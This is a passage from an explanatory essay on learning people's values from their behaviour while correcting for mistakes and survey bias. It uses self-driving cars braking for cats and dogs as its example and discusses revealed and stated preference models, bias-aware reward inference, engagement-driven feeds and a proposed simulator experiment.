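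Suppose that 1 per cent of pedestrians who are watching the traffic step out in front of a car, and 5 per cent of those looking at their phones do. A driver brakes for the pedestrians watching the traffic but not for those on their phones. If the driver cares equally about both groups and braking has the same drawbacks in both cases, no weight on pedestrians' safety makes both choices right, so at least one is a mistake. But the choices are consistent if the driver cares less about people on their phones because he thinks they are to blame for the danger. The analyst has to rule this out by assumption or by asking the driver.

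This test finds errors without measuring values. A driver who passes may still be making mistakes, but the test could help engineers decide which demonstrations to correct. In Rambachan's simulations, an algorithm that replaced judges only where their mistakes were demonstrable did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20 per cent better on a worst-case measure that combined missed court dates with detentions. Replacing the judges entirely could make that measure up to 25 per cent worse, depending on the weights. Engineers could similarly overrule drivers in scenes where their choices fit no plausible preference and copy them elsewhere.

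### Fitting surveys and behaviour together

Transport planners often have both records of journeys and answers to hypothetical questions. In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way to estimate one set of weights from both. Applied to braking, their two logit equations would be:

road: log odds of braking = (βx + αw) / σ_road

survey: log odds of braking = (βx + γz) / σ_survey

Here x represents the factors that matter in both settings, such as the kind of animal and the length of the delay, and β represents their weights, which are the same in both equations. The terms w and z represent influences found in only one setting, such as darkness on the road or the wording of a survey question, and each σ is a noise scale.

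The data can reveal only the ratio of the noise scales, μ = σ_road/σ_survey. The analyst sets σ_road to 1 and searches for the values of β, α, γ and μ that make the recorded choices and the survey answers, taken together, as probable as possible. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, note that this requires at least two shared weights. An invented example shows why:

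| | Road | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for sparing a dog | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Coefficient for avoiding 10 seconds' delay | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Delay that a dog is worth | 30 s | 30 s | 75 s |

In survey A, both coefficients are twice as large as on the road. People have the same values in both settings but answer the survey with half the noise, so μ is 2. In survey B, the dog's coefficient is also twice as large, but the coefficient for delay is smaller than on the road. No single change in noise can produce that, so the weights must differ. An analyst who measured only the dog's coefficient could not tell the two surveys apart.

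If the analyst combines the road data with survey B anyway, the method will return a figure between 30 and 75 seconds. The figure will depend partly on which dataset is larger and less noisy, and it may match neither what people do nor what they say.

Something like this may have happened in an early application. In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada studied how many travellers would switch to a railway if it ran more high-grade trains. Their estimate of what business travellers would pay to save an hour was $10 from actual trips, $3 from survey answers and $4 from the combined model. A rough likelihood-ratio test on their published figures suggests that the difference between the two datasets is real, because forcing them to share weights worsened the fit by an amount that chance would produce only about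 once in 400 tries. The test somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because it treats all the answers as independent even though each person gave several. *Combining RP and SP data* makes the same criticism of a popular shortcut for estimating the noise ratio.

The weights estimated from driving probably differ from those estimated from a survey about animals. A driver who fails to see a dog appears to value it less, but the estimated value of time is unaffected. In the survey, hypothetical bias may raise the dog's value more than the value of time. Both errors widen the gap between the survey and the road, and a noise scale corrects neither because it adjusts all the weights by the same factor. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), which uses the same method, describes noisier survey answers as consistent with hypothetical bias. But people who want to sound kind exaggerate particular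 preferences, whereas noise makes every preference look weaker.

Other evidence casts doubt on the assumption of shared weights. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices with the valuations they state, in 84 groups of data from earlier experiments. After allowing for different amounts of noise, it frequently rejects the hypothesis that both express the same preferences. That result depends on assuming that noise and differences between people follow bell curves.

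Survey answers can also help when the weights people state differ from those behind their behaviour. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses survey answers to group similar people. Suppose that drivers who like cats tend to live on quiet streets, where they meet more of them. Comparing how often drivers brake for cats and for dogs would then partly compare different drivers. An analyst could instead compare drivers who gave the same survey answers, then average the results over all drivers. The answers may be exaggerated, as long as they reflect whatever traits affect both where people drive and how they brake. The method works best when the answers and driving records come from the same people; otherwise it gives only a range of estimates. It corrects for differences in which drivers meet cats, but not for drivers failing to see them.

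Noise varies within surveys too. Bradley and Daly reanalysed a Dutch railway survey in which people made about 13 choices each between pairs of train services. The coefficients for the twelfth choice were about a third as large as those for the second, presumably because people had grown tired and careless. In another survey, Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service, and their lower rankings were much noisier than their top ones. When the analysis ignored this difference in noise, avoiding a change of bus appeared to be worth about as much as a 20 per cent faster journey. When the analysis allowed for it, avoiding the change appeared to be worth 2.3 times as much. Bradley and Daly also found that noise alone did not explain all the differences between ranks. A survey about animals should therefore be short and present its questions in random order.

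### Building the errors into the model

An analyst can also write a model of how people go wrong. The simplest is a lapse rate, λ. Suppose a driver intends to spare an animal with probability p but does the opposite of what they intend in a fraction λ of cases. The share of animals spared is then

q = (1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p), which gives p = (q − λ)/(1 − 2λ).

The lapse rate has to come from situations where the right action is obvious, such as the trials with an empty lane in the virtual cars. Small mistakes in it can matter a great deal:

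| Animals spared | Log odds, ignoring lapses | Log odds if λ is 10% | Log odds if λ is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 86% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Changing the lapse rate λ from 10 to 12 per cent barely affects estimates of weak preferences, but it considerably changes estimates of strong ones, which matter most when lives are at stake. The lapse rate may also be higher in complicated scenes than in the obvious ones used to measure it.

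More elaborate models include particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, an observer who assumes that people are rational will conclude that this person prefers doughnuts. The method also allows for a person who prefers the café but failed to foresee the temptation. It calculates how each kind of person would behave and gives more probability to those who match the record. If the person later takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Volunteers who saw similar choices also attributed some of them to error. A researcher still has to list the right errors in advance.

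Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that requirement in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. One version of their method works like this:

1. Watch the demonstrator do tasks whose goals the researcher already knows.
2. Train a network to predict the demonstrator's actions from the task and the goal. The network is now a model of the planner.
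3. Keep that network fixed and watch the demonstrator do a task whose goal is unknown.
4. Search for the reward function that leads the network to predict what the demonstrator did.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on simulated demonstrators, and it did only slightly better than assuming noisy rationality. According to Chan, Critch and Dragan, Shah and colleagues attributed this to their network, which was less reliable than an exact planning calculation. Chan, Critch and Dragan later used exact calculations and got much larger gains. Even an observer who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. But they did not offer a practical method for real drivers.

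An experimenter could give drivers known goals by paying them. In a simulator, drivers might earn a fixed amount for each cat they avoid and lose a fixed amount for each second of delay. If the reward is large, the cats they still hit would show how well they see and react. The experimenter would then apply the same error rates to rounds without payment. This assumes that people look equally hard for cats whether or not they are paid, which seems doubtful, but the experimenter could check it with an eye-tracker. Drivers' errors may also change with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind treat the demonstrator's policy as fixed, so a model of someone's errors in the first hour may be wrong by the fifth.

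### Better demonstrations

Preventing errors is easier than correcting them, and the easiest way is to give drivers more time. In virtual cars, people made far fewer obvious mistakes with four seconds to decide than with one. On real roads, engineers could give more weight to recordings in which an animal was visible from a long way off. More time wouldn't fix some errors, such as misjudging how many minutes a higher speed saves.

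Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest nearly the opposite, training people to demonstrate short-sightedly because that can reveal more about what they want. The idea is interesting for laboratory work, but a car that simply cloned these demonstrations would drive badly.

Interventions also provide evidence, because people supervising driver-assistance software can brake or take the wheel when they dislike what the car is doing. A driver who brakes as the car approaches a squirrel has probably seen it and objected to hitting it. But if the driver does nothing, they may approve, trust the car to stop or be looking elsewhere, so only the interventions are informative.

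People can be mistaken even when they deliberately override a machine. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice about bail, and 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Accuracy is a fair test there because the judge and the algorithm are predicting the same thing. A driver might override a car because they want something different, or because they wrongly thought it hadn't detected an animal on the road. A company could ask the driver at the end of the trip which it was.

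It could also replay the clip and ask what the car should have done, which gives drivers time to think and notice what they missed. The clip should stop before the outcome, because drivers who have just watched a cat die will say that the car should have braked. It should also show what was behind the car. Companies have far too many recordings to ask about them all, but the method of Benac and colleagues could help them choose by picking out the parts of a dataset where nearly identical recorded situations led to different actions. A driver's explanation would be most useful for those scenes.

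### What people click and what they want

Social media companies face a similar problem, since their ranking systems learn from what users click, share and linger over. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a user with two sets of preferences: an impulsive set that keeps the user scrolling, and a deliberate set that determines whether opening the app is worthwhile. They argue that a company that sincerely wants to make users happy can still fail if it observes only their engagement.

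In a simplified version, the impulsive side keeps the user scrolling after each post with a fixed probability, and each post takes time worth 0.5 units.

| Feed | Chance of scrolling on | Average posts seen | Value of each post | Net benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tempting | 90% | 10 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Tempting and worse | 90% | 10 | 0.4 | −1 |

A company that measures posts seen will prefer the tempting feed to the useful one, although users gain a fifth as much from the tempting feed. If its posts get slightly worse, a visit is no longer worthwhile and the user's deliberate side deletes the app, so engagement falls from ten posts to none with little warning. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement and welfare can rise together when a company improves its content in other ways, so high engagement isn't always a bad sign.

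In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with the newest tweets from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both sets. The algorithm showed more angry tweets and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose, and said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

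The researchers then ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers. People may want to hear less from their opponents even after careful thought. If so, the echo chamber reflects their values, and any objection to it must rest on something other than those values.

### A proposed experiment with cats

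The following design, which is not taken from the papers above, combines parts of all these methods. It would measure how many seconds of delay a driver would accept to avoid hitting a cat.

1. **Make delay real.** Recruit a few hundred drivers for a simulator with a working brake. They go home when they finish the route, so every second they wait is a second of their own time.
2. **Measure their errors.** In the first rounds, pay them well for each cat they avoid. Use pale and black cats, by day and by night, and track the drivers' eyes. This gives the share of cats they see in each condition.
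3. **Measure the trade-off.** Stop the payments. Put a cat in the lane with plenty of warning, an empty road behind and no way round. The dashboard says how long the cat will take to move, from two seconds to two minutes, chosen at random. The driver can wait or drive on.
4. **Include a control.** In some trials, replace the cat with an empty cardboard box that the wind will blow away after the stated time. Drivers who wait equally long for the box are probably protecting the car.
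5. **Replay and ask.** Show each driver up to ten of their own clips, stopped before the outcome. Ask whether they had seen the cat and what they would want a self-driving car to do.

The analyst would then fit

chance of waiting = s × 1/(1 + e^(−(c − dt)/σ))

where s is the share of cats seen, c the weight on the cat, d the weight on a second of delay, t the delay and σ the noise scale. The cat is worth c/d seconds, a ratio in which the noise scale cancels. Running the same trials with a dog would give a comparison between the two animals.

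Correcting for s, the share of cats that drivers see, could make a large difference. Suppose drivers who see the cat wait 90 per cent of the time when the delay is 5 seconds and 50 per cent of the time when it is 20 seconds. The cat is then worth 20 seconds to them, because that is the delay at which they wait half the time. If they see only 55 per cent of black cats at night, they will wait for those cats 49.5 per cent of the time when the delay is 5 seconds and 27.5 per cent when it is 20. An analyst who ignored the missed cats would conclude that a black cat at night was worth less than 5 seconds.

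A model could match the choices in these trials and still have the wrong weights. Tran and colleagues say testing recovered preferences requires an intervention, or data whose true weights the researcher knows. The experimenter could therefore add an alarm that warns drivers of every cat at night. If the model is right, drivers should wait as often at night as during the day, with c/d unchanged. If they still wait less often for black cats, either the alarm doesn't work or they care less about black cats.

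Because no real cat is in danger, drivers might wait less than they would on a road, or more if they want to impress the experimenter. For half of the drivers, the experimenter could donate a few pounds to an animal shelter for every cat they spare. A large difference between the halves would suggest that how drivers treat imaginary cats is a poor guide to how they would treat real ones.

Some drivers will wait 20 seconds in the simulator and later say that a car should wait a minute. The experimenter should show them both figures and ask which they stand by on reflection. Drivers who can't decide may have no definite weight for a cat, and the experimenter should report their result as a range from 20 seconds to a minute.
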